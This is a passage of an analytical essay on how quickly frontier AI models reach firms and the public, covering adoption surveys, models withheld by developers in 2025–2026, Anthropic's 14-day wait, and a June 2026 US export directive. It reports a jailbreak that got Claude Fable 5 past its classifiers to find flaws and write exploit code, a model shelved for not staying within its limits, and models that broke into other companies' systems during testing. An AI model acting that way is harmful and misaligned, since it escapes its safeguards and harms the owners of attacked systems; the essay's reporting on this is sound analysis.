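The totals are far above the Census Bureau's partly because the surveys reached different people. Goldman's results cover only owners who signed up for a business course, and they are probably keener on new tools than most. The wording also matters, since an executive may count a firm as a user even if nobody there used AI in the past two weeks. So the proportion of firms "using AI" in 2026 could be either a quarter or more than three-quarters, depending on who is asked and how.

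The surveys agree more closely on how heavily firms use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. Only the Chamber's respondents sounded dependent on AI, and the Chamber is a lobby group that was also collecting their concerns about AI laws.

This distinction matters because step 5 of the argument relies on people having tools nearly as good as the newest system. A company whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot to tidy an email has the subscription, but it lacks the practice, the checks on the AI's mistakes and the connections to its own records that it would need to get much out of a strong model. According to The Tribune, 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

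Even shallow use of AI could help a firm adopt better models sooner. The firm already has a contract and staff who know how to use the service, and the supplier may replace the old model without the firm doing anything. This works well when the new model does the same job better. But if a model can run a department's accounts for a week on its own, the firm has to decide what it may spend, who checks it and who answers for its errors.

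### The electric motor and "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect firms to take decades to reorganise around AI. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but only as fast as the organisations using them could adapt. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and adopting those products. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the other two. A company can get a new model in an afternoon, but it still has to retrain people, change its procedures and sometimes wait for the law to change.

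Safety is their other main reason. When mistakes can kill or ruin people, users want to know how a system behaves before they trust it, and developers' tests are often too optimistic. One example they cite is a tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. After that kind of experience, it is reasonable for hospitals to wait for evidence.

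AI tools have a historical precedent in the electric motor, as the economist Paul David described it. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine through long shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. When electricity arrived, owners commonly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the rest. 24 Chasa reports that electrification improved the productivity of American factories only in the 1920s, about four decades after it began. The large gains came when owners put a small motor on each machine and redesigned the building, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work.

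An executive who uses a chatbot for 1.5 hours a week, in a firm that has otherwise changed nothing, is at a similar stage to the owner who swapped one engine for another. But AI may spread faster than this comparison suggests. Software needs no new building, and most office workers already have a computer that can access it. An AI that can do a whole job may also fit into a firm designed for people, because it can read the same instructions and answer the same messages. It could also help plan the reorganisation. These advantages would shorten the adoption lag as the tools improve, though winning regulators' approval or customers' trust would still take time.

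The more serious objection is that AI research doesn't depend on AI tools being widely adopted. As Davidson pointed out, developers can use a new model themselves, with less regulation. A failed experiment also wastes computing time, whereas a mistake in medicine can hurt a patient. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff went from copying code out of chatbots to having agents write whole files within about three years. Factories took decades to make a comparable change.

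Even deliberate delays inside such a company are short. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Amodei recommended developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though Anthropic began with 14. A hospital would probably take longer than that to choose a supplier.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer by arguing that some abilities come only from use in the world. Developers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to gather experience on real roads, and do so gradually because errors were dangerous. A laboratory that kept its tools in-house would fall behind in such work. This is a good reason to doubt that fast AI research will soon produce a reliable surgeon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will produce better AI researchers. Much of the feedback in programming is immediate, such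 as whether a program runs or a trained model gets a higher score.

Slow adoption could undermine the argument from diffusion, though it is often taken as reassurance about AI and may be reassuring about jobs or the pace of ordinary economic change. If institutions slow adoption in hospitals and ministries but hardly affect AI research, the developers' tools improve quickly while everyone else lags behind in learning to use them. Christiano's test of world output would then also give little warning, since most of the economy would not yet have changed.

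A tool arrives in time only if the release lag and the adoption lag together are shorter than the time left before human-level AI. Suppose, generously, that developers keep nothing secret and sell every model on the day it works, so the release lag is zero. If the Census trend continues, half of American businesses will be using some AI about seven years after ChatGPT appeared. Suppose also that the next generation of tools needs only half as long, because firms already have accounts and some experience, and that by then firms rely on the tools they use. The adoption lag is then three and a half years. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take three years to go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. On those figures, most firms would still not be relying on the first of these tools when human-level AI arrived.

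## Models held back by their developers, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, developers announced several models that most customers could not use until months later, and a few that customers could not use at all. These cases test step 3 of the argument, that developers sell what is worth money.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic may have finished training Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, the earliest date that Cloutier and colleagues considered. In April it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding security flaws in widely used software. It did not offer the model to the public, because a model that is good at finding flaws also helps people who want to exploit them. The restriction gave defenders some time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

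HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that by early June the programme had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, some in major operating systems. Anyone who installs a repaired operating system benefits from Mythos without using it, so a tool can protect people it has not reached. The argument from diffusion does not account for this. But the protection depends on what the tool's owner chooses to look for and on software makers repairing the flaws, and it gives outsiders no defence against the owner.

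Anthropic's own staff could use the model throughout this period. The company regularly tests how much its models can speed up a piece of code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of a project's time such code takes up. If it takes up a tenth, a 52-fold improvement shortens the project by just under a tenth. Anthropic also found that Claude was still much weaker than people at deciding which problems were worth solving.

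On 9 June Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. The same safety document covered Fable 5 and a new restricted model, Mythos 5, which Anthropic said could significantly help well-resourced attackers if run without safeguards. General customers had waited about two months longer than the selected organisations, and up to 114 days from the end of training. A government order suspended Fable 5 later in June.

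### How long customers waited

Companies rarely publish the date a model first worked, so most release lags are estimates with only a lower or an upper limit. GPT-4 is an exception, with a known lag of 218 days. OpenAI said it spent six months of that time on safety research, risk assessment and improvements.

OpenAI's next well-known case was an experimental model that reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the contest on which Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet. Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August but would not release the olympiad model for months. Field and colleagues call the model a version of GPT-5, which would make the lag only a few weeks, but OpenAI described it at the time as a separate research model. It does not appear to have gone on sale under its own name. Customers had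 an equivalent by September 2026 at the latest, when GPT-6 Astra became available. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 98% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics questions. An earlier product may well have matched the olympiad model.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that the model, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level on the company's own scale for computer-security risk. It began supplying Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to add paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced requests about computer attacks, so ordinary customers got most of the model's abilities but not the ones that worried OpenAI most.

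OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI had set. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but restricted access at first. About a month later, the commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Argon was still under evaluation, and he looked ahead to a version 6.2 of Astra.

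In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a system it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians could read and check the results, but they could not put their own questions to the system. The possibility that developers would withhold models in this way weakened Hanson's case for trade.

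| Model | Working by | Outside access | Release lag for the public | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Public in March 2023 | 218 days | Newer models have replaced it |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | No release under its own name found | At most about 14 months, counting Astra as an equivalent | Stronger products are on sale |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mid-February 2026 at the earliest | Selected organisations in April; public got Fable 5 on 9 June | At most 114 days | Fable 5.1 followed in September |
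| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 at the latest | Selected organisations on 3 September, then subscribers | At least 27 days | On sale, without its full security abilities |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 at the latest | None | Still open | Unreleased in late October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 at the latest | Restricted | Still open, at least four weeks | Under evaluation in late October |
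| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 at the latest | Its manuscripts only | Still open, at least a month | Unreleased in early October |

The completed lags alone understate how long developers hold models back, because a model that never goes on sale has no final figure. The list also omits any model that a company has kept completely secret. But among the known cases, a wait of a few months is normal, and nobody has shown that a company is permanently withholding a finished general-purpose model much stronger than its products.

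The public waited less time for Mythos than for GPT-4, but AI was also improving faster. METR's older data show the length of task that models could handle doubling about every seven months, so it would have doubled once during the 218-day wait for GPT-4. Anthropic more recently put the doubling time at about four months. At that pace, task length would have grown by a factor of 1.9 during the 114-day wait for Mythos. By this measure, Anthropic's staff could have had nearly as large an advantage over the public in 2026 as OpenAI's staff had in 2023.

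### What researchers expected

In an interview study published in March 2026, Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research. They found 7 of their 25 participants through published papers, 8 through conference workshops and 10 through personal contacts and recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

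The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place before Mythos existed. The first author sorted the arguments into themes. The team gave Claude anonymous transcripts one at a time to classify each person's overall position, and Claude could answer "unsure".

Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal and four expected a public release. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of them thought it would depend on the company. "Internal" generally meant withheld from the public and from customers, but not necessarily from the government. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments would increasingly reserve advanced programming and research systems for themselves.

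The participants' reasons are more useful than the totals, which come from a small group chosen partly through acquaintances and can't be taken as the opinion of the field. Even if the sample were random, 10 out of 20 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%. One person also devised the themes, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have sorted the arguments the same way.

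| Reason to keep the model | Interviews | Reason to release it | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals would use it to catch up | 12 | The company needs money | 10 |
| Computing power is scarce | 10 | The government may insist on access | 7 |
| Others may misuse or copy it | 6 | Some companies depend on sales or value openness | 6 |
| | | Customers know uses that the company does not | 4 |
| | | Secrets get out anyway | 3 |

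### What a company gains by selling

Anthropic's finances show how strong the need for money can be. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American securities regulator on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Most of this came from customers who pay by how much they use the models. These customers can move to a competitor without waiting for a contract to end, and five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

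Anthropic wrote in an earlier draft of its prospectus that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive. Reuters saw the draft, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* summarises Reuters' findings. Anthropic's third quarter is consistent with the draft's account. Revenue rose 45% in three months, which thezvi considered disappointing by the company's standards. He attributed the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of Astra.

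Anthropic has also agreed to buy computing power worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Some of the agreements are conditional, but commitments of this size make it hard for the company to turn away customers.

Anthropic could go without sales for a while. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If computing cost $80 billion a year and Anthropic sold nothing, about $213 billion would last a little over two and a half years. This estimate ignores wages and whatever Anthropic spent or earned after June, and it assumes that lenders and shareholders would tolerate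 the plan. Even so, the period is close to Davidson's median estimate of three years for takeoff. Hanson's imaginary UberTool needed investors who would support it through a long period without sales, and by late 2026 at least one AI company had raised money on roughly that scale.

Customers also contribute knowledge. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that developers have strong reasons to trade with the rest of the world because they know so little about fields other than AI. This is close to Hall's argument for specialising. It applies well to medicine or law, where customers have records and experience that an AI company lacks, but less well to AI research, where the developer is itself an expert.

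Leaks by staff give developers a weaker reason to sell their models. Researchers change employers and boast about their results, and rivals sometimes make the same discovery independently. A company that expects its secrets to last only a few months gains less by hiding a model, and may prefer to sell the model while the company is still ahead. But employees can reveal that a model exists, or roughly how it works, without giving anyone the means to run it. The public knew about OpenAI's olympiad model within days but still could not use it.

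### What a company gains by keeping

Companies most often gave safety as the reason for the delays in 2026, and the restricted releases of Mythos and Astra are consistent with that. OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which probably cost it revenue, after finding that the model did not reliably stay within its limits. But a company can also cite safety for a delay that suits it for other reasons, and outsiders usually can't tell the difference. Keeping a model in-house also doesn't remove the danger. Scripps News notes that some models, while their developers were testing them, broke into other companies' systems.

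Developers also worry that rivals will copy a model by training their own on its answers, a method known as distillation. Rivals can do this through public access, without stealing the model itself. One participant in the interviews expected companies to respond by keeping their largest models private and selling smaller ones distilled from them. Customers would always have a recent product, but the strongest models would never be released. The lag before customers got something nearly as good might still be short.

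When computing power is scarce, developers must choose between serving customers and running experiments, because a chip can't do both at once. Another participant argued that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and earned $1.82 in revenue per dollar spent. The return on the chips that served customers was higher, since the total also includes training. Still, if a tenfold return on research were typical, Anthropic would gain more by using those chips for research.

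It probably isn't typical, because a company runs its most promising experiments first and each later one tends to be worth less. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing, customers pay $2 for each, and the xth unit it uses for research is worth $60/x. The 30th unit of research is worth $2, so the company keeps 30 units and sells 70. If a better model doubles the value of research, the company keeps 60 and sells 40. If the value triples, it keeps 90 and sells 10.

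In this example the company moves its chips to the work that pays best and leaves customers to share the rest, without ever deciding to withhold anything. Customers would notice higher prices and tighter usage limits long before the company refused to sell to them, although higher prices would also give it a reason to keep serving them. Step 3 could therefore fail gradually while every model remained officially on sale.

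The value of research rises as AI does more of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic by August. Claude collaborated on roughly 90% of the company's research and development, including the 26% it led. A rival with the same model could do the same work, which is why the interview participants mentioned competitive advantage more than any other reason for secrecy.

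*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that using AI to speed up research may make models advance faster than the matching safety measures. Anthropic uses the phrase "closing the loop" for a stage at which AI agents build and train their own successors. thezvi goes further, reading the filing to mean that closing the loop is the core of the business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

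If he is right, Anthropic is selling models partly to pay for a system that would be valuable mainly inside the company. Selling new models and doing research then support each other as long as Anthropic needs money for chips. They conflict if chips run short, or if releasing the next model would help competitors too much.

### A scenario, a warning and the law

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts that conflict in detail. A fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps its Agent-2 model for its own research early in 2027. By March it has the stronger Agent-3. In July it sells the public a smaller version, Agent-3-mini, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person.

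The four months between Agent-3 and its public version are about as long as the longest possible lag for Mythos. But OpenBrain's research during those months goes many times as fast as it would without AI, whereas METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A four-month wait could therefore be tolerable in 2026 and disastrous under the story's conditions, even if no company became more secretive.

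Acharya and Delaney argue that companies already have AI systems well ahead of what the public can use, and increasingly keep them in-house. These systems would be the first to develop dangerous abilities in computer attacks or biology, and the first to help build their successors. They call the systems both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious weakness, since a foreign government could steal them while the public and outside auditors remain unaware of the danger.

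Both works treat theft as a likely consequence of secrecy. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. Such a theft shortens the follower lag for one government but gives nothing to hospitals, small firms or anyone else. It may also delay a public release, because the developer is likely to tighten security. Acharya and Delaney therefore want both more oversight of internal models and better protection. These aims conflict a little, because each inspector who learns how a model works could leak it.

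The law so far requires only limited disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they make a new frontier model available to anyone outside the company, but not when only employees use it. The largest developers must still publish their general approach to catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of those risks, but the public has no right to see the summaries.

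The European Union's AI Act mostly applies to models that a company puts on the market. Its preamble exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service, and the use doesn't affect people's rights. A model that serves as a research assistant in building the next commercial model may not clearly qualify.

So the public can learn how a company says it manages its internal models, but not which ones it has or how good they are. That is enough to show whether a company has a safety procedure, but not to measure the release lag. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei proposed risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Regulators could then forbid internal use as well as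 commercial release.

### The pause and the 14-day wait

Amodei made these proposals in an essay on 30 November 2026, where he also announced steps that Anthropic was taking alone. It had paused the general release of new frontier models, delayed the full internal use of one, and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Existing Claude models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

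Anthropic said the delay in training did not follow from any particular safety or security incident. It used the time to strengthen security and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. According to Mathur, the company had already moved dozens of employees to this work, was moving more than 100 others, and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei called the delays costly, but ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. One day's trading is weak evidence of why investors bought, but there was no sign that they punished the company.

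The last measure was a waiting period. Anthropic will not use a model that advances the frontier in research to develop later ones until 14 days after it finishes training the model, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait.

This rule keeps developers from using a tool they made, whereas Tomasik's fallback is based on the assumption that they can use it. For two weeks, Anthropic's researchers must use older models for research that advances later models, including the new model's successor. They can still test the new model and study its behaviour during that time, so the rule slows development somewhat but gives them time to understand the new model.

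The cost of that trade depends on how much better the new model is. If it would make research r times as fast as its predecessor does, a wait of w days delays the work by

w × (1 − 1/r) days.

If a new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 14-day wait sets research back by 2.8 days. The setback is 7 days if the model doubles the speed of research and 12.6 days if it increases the speed tenfold. The rule therefore sets Anthropic back little while progress is gradual, but by nearly the full 14 days when a new model is far better than the last.

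The wait also limits how often a new model can help build the next one. The ever-shorter doublings in Christiano's example could no longer all fit into two years if there were a compulsory wait between them. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year in which one model helps build its successor, a 60-day wait allows six, and a 90-day wait allows four.

That makes Anthropic's choice of 14 days important if AI ever becomes able to improve itself quickly. A 14-day wait would prevent an explosion within hours or days, but would still allow enormous changes within a year. If every round doubled a model's ability, which is far faster than anything seen so far, the 26 rounds that fit in a year would multiply it by 67 million. The rule also leaves Anthropic to judge which models advance the frontier. And because the wait begins only after training, it doesn't restrict improvements made during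 one long training run.

The effect on people outside Anthropic depends on which restrictions apply together. Anthropic's advantage over its customers grows if it pauses sales of a model but lets its researchers use it, and stays roughly the same if it withholds the model from both for the same time. The 14-day wait alone could let customers use a new model for AI research before Anthropic's own researchers, but the pause in general releases prevents that while it lasts.

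Anthropic's rivals are not obliged to wait and can use their new models on the first day, so the more a model speeds up research, the more Anthropic loses by waiting. In October thezvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would do no more to slow down on its own than admit outside evaluators. A month later Anthropic did go further, but it chose a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest its chief executive had recommended.

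## A government order that withdrew two models: June 2026

Five months before Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, the US government restricted the company's models with almost no warning. On Friday 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days before. By the end of that night, no customer anywhere could use either model.

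### From a voluntary framework to a compulsory letter

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models were capable enough at computer attack and defence to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before supplying them to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners with officials.

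One clause says nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits the clause to David Sacks, a Trump adviser who associated licensing with regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests and answers that could help an attacker. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved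 its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, that got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. This worried officials because a user who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, failed, and then turned to export controls. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Washington time. Its executives had less than 90 minutes to remove the models, according to a New York Times report summarised in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*.

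### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

Export controls limit which goods and technologies people may send abroad. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

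Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". The letter required a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It therefore applied to an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa as well as to a customer in Seoul, but not to permanent residents of the United States, who count as "US persons".

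Anthropic could not separate these groups in an evening because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, warned that the rule could extend to a foreign employee who used a model through an internal tool. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic switched off both models for all customers.

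The legal basis was doubtful. Customers normally use a model on the developer's computers and receive only its answers. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had advised in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. One customer, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. But Anthropic complied the same night, so these doubts did not delay the shutdown.

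Remote access also explains why one letter was enough. Customers sent requests to Fable 5 but never had a copy of it, so its owner could cut them all off at once. An order of this kind could not remove an open-weight model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. The argument from diffusion treats a tool as having spread once people use it, but if they use it remotely, a government can reverse that spread without owning any part of the developer.

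### Security fears and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick wrote in his letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters. He gave no details of the evidence. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April for a similar reason, to let defenders repair flaws first.

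Anthropic replied within hours. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model for such a reason, new releases would essentially stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

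Over the next two weeks Anthropic tested other models on the same problems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code.

This defence applies the argument from diffusion to attackers. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry use such comparisons when rating jailbreaks. Its draft scores each jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

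However, the comparison covers only the abilities that Amazon's researchers had exposed. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so a bypass that exposed all those abilities would have been serious. Nobody had found such a bypass by the end of June.

Independent specialists supported Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the matter. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read Amazon's paper and told the Wall Street Journal that the technique was not a jailbreak, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

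The government may have had a second concern, which these tests do not address. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* covers a similar report. A partner with authorised access would not need a jailbreak, so restricting who may use the model would make more sense as a response to this concern than to a fault in Fable's safeguards. The government has not published enough evidence to show which concern mattered more.

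### The return of the models

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they considered both extraordinarily strong, which makes it harder to see why the old ones justified a shutdown.

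The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which included more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

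| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved American organisations and their foreign staff; Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | On sale again worldwide | Available again; talks on access for more partners continued |

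The directive had lasted 18 days. In Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick says Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of these and future models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. After the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

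CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a public message from Lutnick saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any power to require approval. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety and governance.

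### The cost to customers

Anthropic's other models stayed on sale throughout, so customers lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best tool. An 18-day delay is short compared with the years that most firms take to reorganise around AI. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.1 in 18 days, but if it doubled every month, it would grow by a factor of 1.5. An order that is a nuisance in 2026 could leave those without access far behind during a fast takeoff, and the June letter set no end date.

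The shutdown may also slow adoption among firms that did not yet depend on AI. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to trace every system that might call a restricted model, check which foreign staff could reach it and prepare a substitute. The advice is sensible, but it adds work before a firm can rely on a new model and makes heavy dependence on one supplier look riskier. Foreign customers have more reason to hesitate. Semafor reports that European officials and other American allies were frustrated to find that their access depended on decisions in Washington.

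### What Anthropic's own staff lost

Tomasik assumed that even if a government took over AI research and made it secret, the developers would still have their tools. The June directive took two working models away from some of Anthropic's employees, even though it stopped short of nationalisation. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, reported that many foreign nationals at the company would be unable to use the models.

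The exemption for permanent residents made the loss smaller than rumoured. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, was rumoured to be affected, but the ban did not apply to him because he is a permanent resident. The directive also allowed American staff to keep using the models, though Anthropic's two posts do not make clear whether they did. The letter of 26 June restored foreign staff's access to Mythos 5. This ended their 14 days without the abilities of either model, since Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards.

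That happens to match the wait Anthropic adopted in November. Waiting that long loses 2.8 days of research if a new model makes the work 1.25 times as fast. If the directive excluded a quarter of the researchers, the average loss across the group was 0.7 days. The speedup and the share of researchers excluded are both invented, and the average leaves out the difficulty of running a team in which only some members may use the main tool. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions of this kind can "fracture teams".

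The developers mostly kept their tools in June, but only because the order restricted access by nationality. A government that wanted to stop internal use could write a broader order. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a state willing to block models over their hacking abilities might also forbid a company from fully automating AI development. Such a ban would need a different legal basis, because an American company running its own model with American staff exports nothing.

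### Managed releases after the directive

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the government exercised milder control over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the government the model's abilities and, at the government's request, delayed the full public launch. On 26 June it supplied GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. This arrangement followed the outline of the executive order's framework, which was not due until August. OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

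The request added to the release lag without any publicly known order or threat of a penalty. The framework could make such delays routine. If a developer finishes its own tests before the government's 30 days begin, the public waits up to a month longer, plus however long the model stays with trusted partners. If the developer and the government test at the same time, the framework may add almost no delay.

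The Center for AI Safety expected interventions like the June directive to become more frequent. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and later put *Claude Fable 5.2* on general sale, so the directive did not become a standing ban on the company's strongest public models. Requests like the one to OpenAI are harder to count. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra in September after publishing its own security concerns, but a launch could look the same to customers if officials had quietly asked the company to restrict it.

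## Two secret state projects: the atomic bomb and public-key cryptography

The directive of June 2026 restricted who could use a commercial product. Tomasik's fallback dealt with a stronger measure, in which a government takes over the research and keeps the results secret. States have done this with other technologies. The United States built the atomic bomb in secret and then had no nuclear rival for four years. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography in secret in the early 1970s but gained very little from its lead over open research.

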